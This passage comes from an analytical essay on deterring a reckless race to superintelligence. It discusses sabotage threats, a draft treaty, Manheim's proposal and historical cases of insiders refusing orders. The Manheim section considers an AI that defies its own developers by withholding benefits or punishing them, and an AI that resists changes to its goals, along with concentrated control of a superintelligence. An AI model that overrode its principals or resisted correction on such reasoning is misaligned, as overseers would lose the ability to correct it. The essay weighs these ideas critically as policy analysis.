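3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

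Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the deterrent works as its supporters expect. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how the deterrent can fail even if each step is more likely than not.

The main objection is that sabotage could start the war it is supposed to prevent. An attack on American soil would invite retaliation, especially if Washington had promised it. AI data centres also support ordinary businesses and the armed forces, so the victim might mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one. And there is no obvious point when a project becomes intolerable, so a leader could add computing power a little at a time and never give its rivals a clear reason to strike.

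Supporters answer that a rival would start with the least violent measures, leaving time to negotiate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain the sequence of responses beforehand, build data centres away from cities and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services. These precautions would make a misunderstanding less likely, but they would help much less if the leader understood the warning and decided to carry on.

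Unlike a threat of denial, sabotage isn't aimed only at reckless developers. A government that fears domination has as much reason to sabotage a careful project as a reckless one, and perhaps more, because the careful project is more likely to succeed. Passing safety inspections therefore gives a developer little protection unless rivals also believe that it won't use its AI against them.

The international agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 would put enforcement under common rules. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence. Members would first respond to a violator with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. A member could file a complaint if it thought another was misusing its powers to take protective action. The accused member would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint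 and five days to explain itself.

Agreed rules would make an overreaction less likely, and a country that had accepted them would find it harder to call enforcement an act of aggression. But they would be difficult to apply to the two leading members. A surprise inspection would need consensus on an executive council that includes both, so each could apparently block an inspection of itself. The draft also relies on each to watch the other with its own intelligence services. If one caught the other cheating and sanctions failed, it would face the same choice between accepting the project and risking a war.

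The first steps in the draft agreement are the most useful part for a coalition of weaker states. The coalition could stop supplying chips and machinery as soon as a panel found a breach, without waiting to see who won. The racer would still need those supplies then, and the coalition would not have to attack anyone.

### A superintelligence that refuses to reward cheats

Manheim (2026) proposes in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* that the winner's own AI could enforce the rules. Governments, companies and the public would widely agree in advance that nobody should profit from breaking an agreement about how to build superintelligence. A future system would learn of this consensus from its training data. If it shared human values, it would understand treachery and could refuse to reward the people who had cheated to create it, or even punish them. A racer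 that expected this would have less reason to cheat.

The proposal is attractive because it needs no new institution and would work even against a winner that no state could coerce. An AI could also withhold far more than a coalition could, since most of the prize is what the AI would do for its owner. The racer only has to worry that its AI might refuse, because a 10% chance of losing the whole prize is the same expected loss as a certain loss of 10% of it.

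Manheim's mechanism depends first on a particular kind of alignment, which means getting an AI to have the goals and values that people intend. An AI that cared about people might decide that a skipped inspection was in the past and that withholding a cure would only hurt patients, and governments would be tempted to drop their threats for the same reason. The AI might give the cure to everyone and deny its owner only a privileged position, which would be close to what Manheim wants. But it might also accept the owner's excuse that cheating had kept a worse rival from winning.

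A reckless developer is also less likely than a careful one to end up with an aligned AI. Manheim answers that building a misaligned superintelligence would be even more foolish than building one that punished its makers. That is true, but developers who take the danger seriously already have a reason to hold back. The ones who most need deterring tend to think their AI will be both safe and obedient.

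Manheim's assumption about training data is more plausible. If enough people discussed the agreement before anyone built a superintelligence, a developer would find it hard to keep every trace of it out of the data. But an AI can know about a principle without acting on it, just as it can describe a religion without practising it. The same data would include arguments against the agreement and the winner's justification for breaking it. The AI would also need to know that its developer had cheated, and the developer would control much of what it saw. A superintelligence could probably work out the truth eventually, but perhaps only after it had helped its owner take over.

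Control of the system is the largest difficulty. Patell and Guest describe getting AI to reliably refuse certain requests as an unsolved technical problem. Anyone who has a model's weights can also cheaply undo much of its refusal training. A developer that discovered that its AI objected to cheating could try to train the objection away.

Safety rules might even require developers to keep the ability to change an AI's goals, since many researchers think people must be able to correct those goals if the first attempt goes wrong. But a company could also use that ability to remove a principle it finds inconvenient. An AI that resisted such changes would be a better enforcer for Manheim's purposes, but it would also be harder to stop if it misjudged who had cheated.

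Manheim concedes that a developer might build an AI that was loyal only to its makers and ignored everyone else's agreements. He thinks this would be disastrous for the makers, because they couldn't trust such a system, and he hopes most developers would not try. A government that wanted a weapon would probably disagree, because it would want an AI that obeyed orders and would consider it a defect if the AI refused to break a treaty.

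The proposal still seems worth trying, because a public statement takes little effort and Manheim claims only that it would shift incentives slightly. States could make it more effective by adding the principle to their safety standard, which could require developers to publish rules forbidding their AI to help anyone seize power and to let inspectors test whether the AI follows them. This would work only on developers that admit inspectors, but a developer that kept them out would already be in breach of the standard.

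### Who a dominant winner would still need

A winner that can defeat every foreign government may still depend on people at home to carry out its orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners trying to stop the country's break-up sent tanks into Moscow. The commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Staff can have similar influence inside an AI company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. They were defending their chief executive rather than a safety rule, and many had a financial interest in the outcome. But a company that depends on a few hundred specialists cannot easily ignore them if they object to how it is racing.

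This influence would shrink as AI took over their work. Scher and colleagues warn that as few as one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Those people would need no engineers to improve the system and perhaps no soldiers to enforce their orders. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that AI surveillance could make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow. The winner's citizens might then disapprove of its conduct as strongly as foreign governments did, but have no more power to change it.

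Citizens may not object. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. A reckless victory that made people richer and cured their relatives would probably be popular. Foreign condemnation might even help the government by making it look like the victim of jealous rivals.

Allies can hinder a dominant power's plans without being able to stop them. In March 2003, Turkey's parliament refused to let the United States invade Iraq from Turkish territory, despite an offer of billions of dollars in aid. American troops invaded from Kuwait less than three weeks later. A winner with superintelligence would need its allies' bases, ports and intelligence less than the United States did then, and would have more ways around such a refusal.

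Some leaders might want acceptance even if they didn't need it. Patell and Guest think that a dominant United States would lose something by ruling as a tyrant rather than as an admired and prosperous leader, but they don't expect this loss to guarantee restraint. It would matter most to leaders who cared about their reputation abroad, who are probably not the ones other states have most reason to fear.

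Refusing legitimacy is therefore likely to affect the people around the winner more than the winner itself. An engineer or officer who suspects that a project is reckless may keep quiet because everyone else seems to accept it. A public finding by an outside panel would show such people that their doubts were justified and give them a reason to speak up together. They would have to hear of it early enough to act while the project still needed them.
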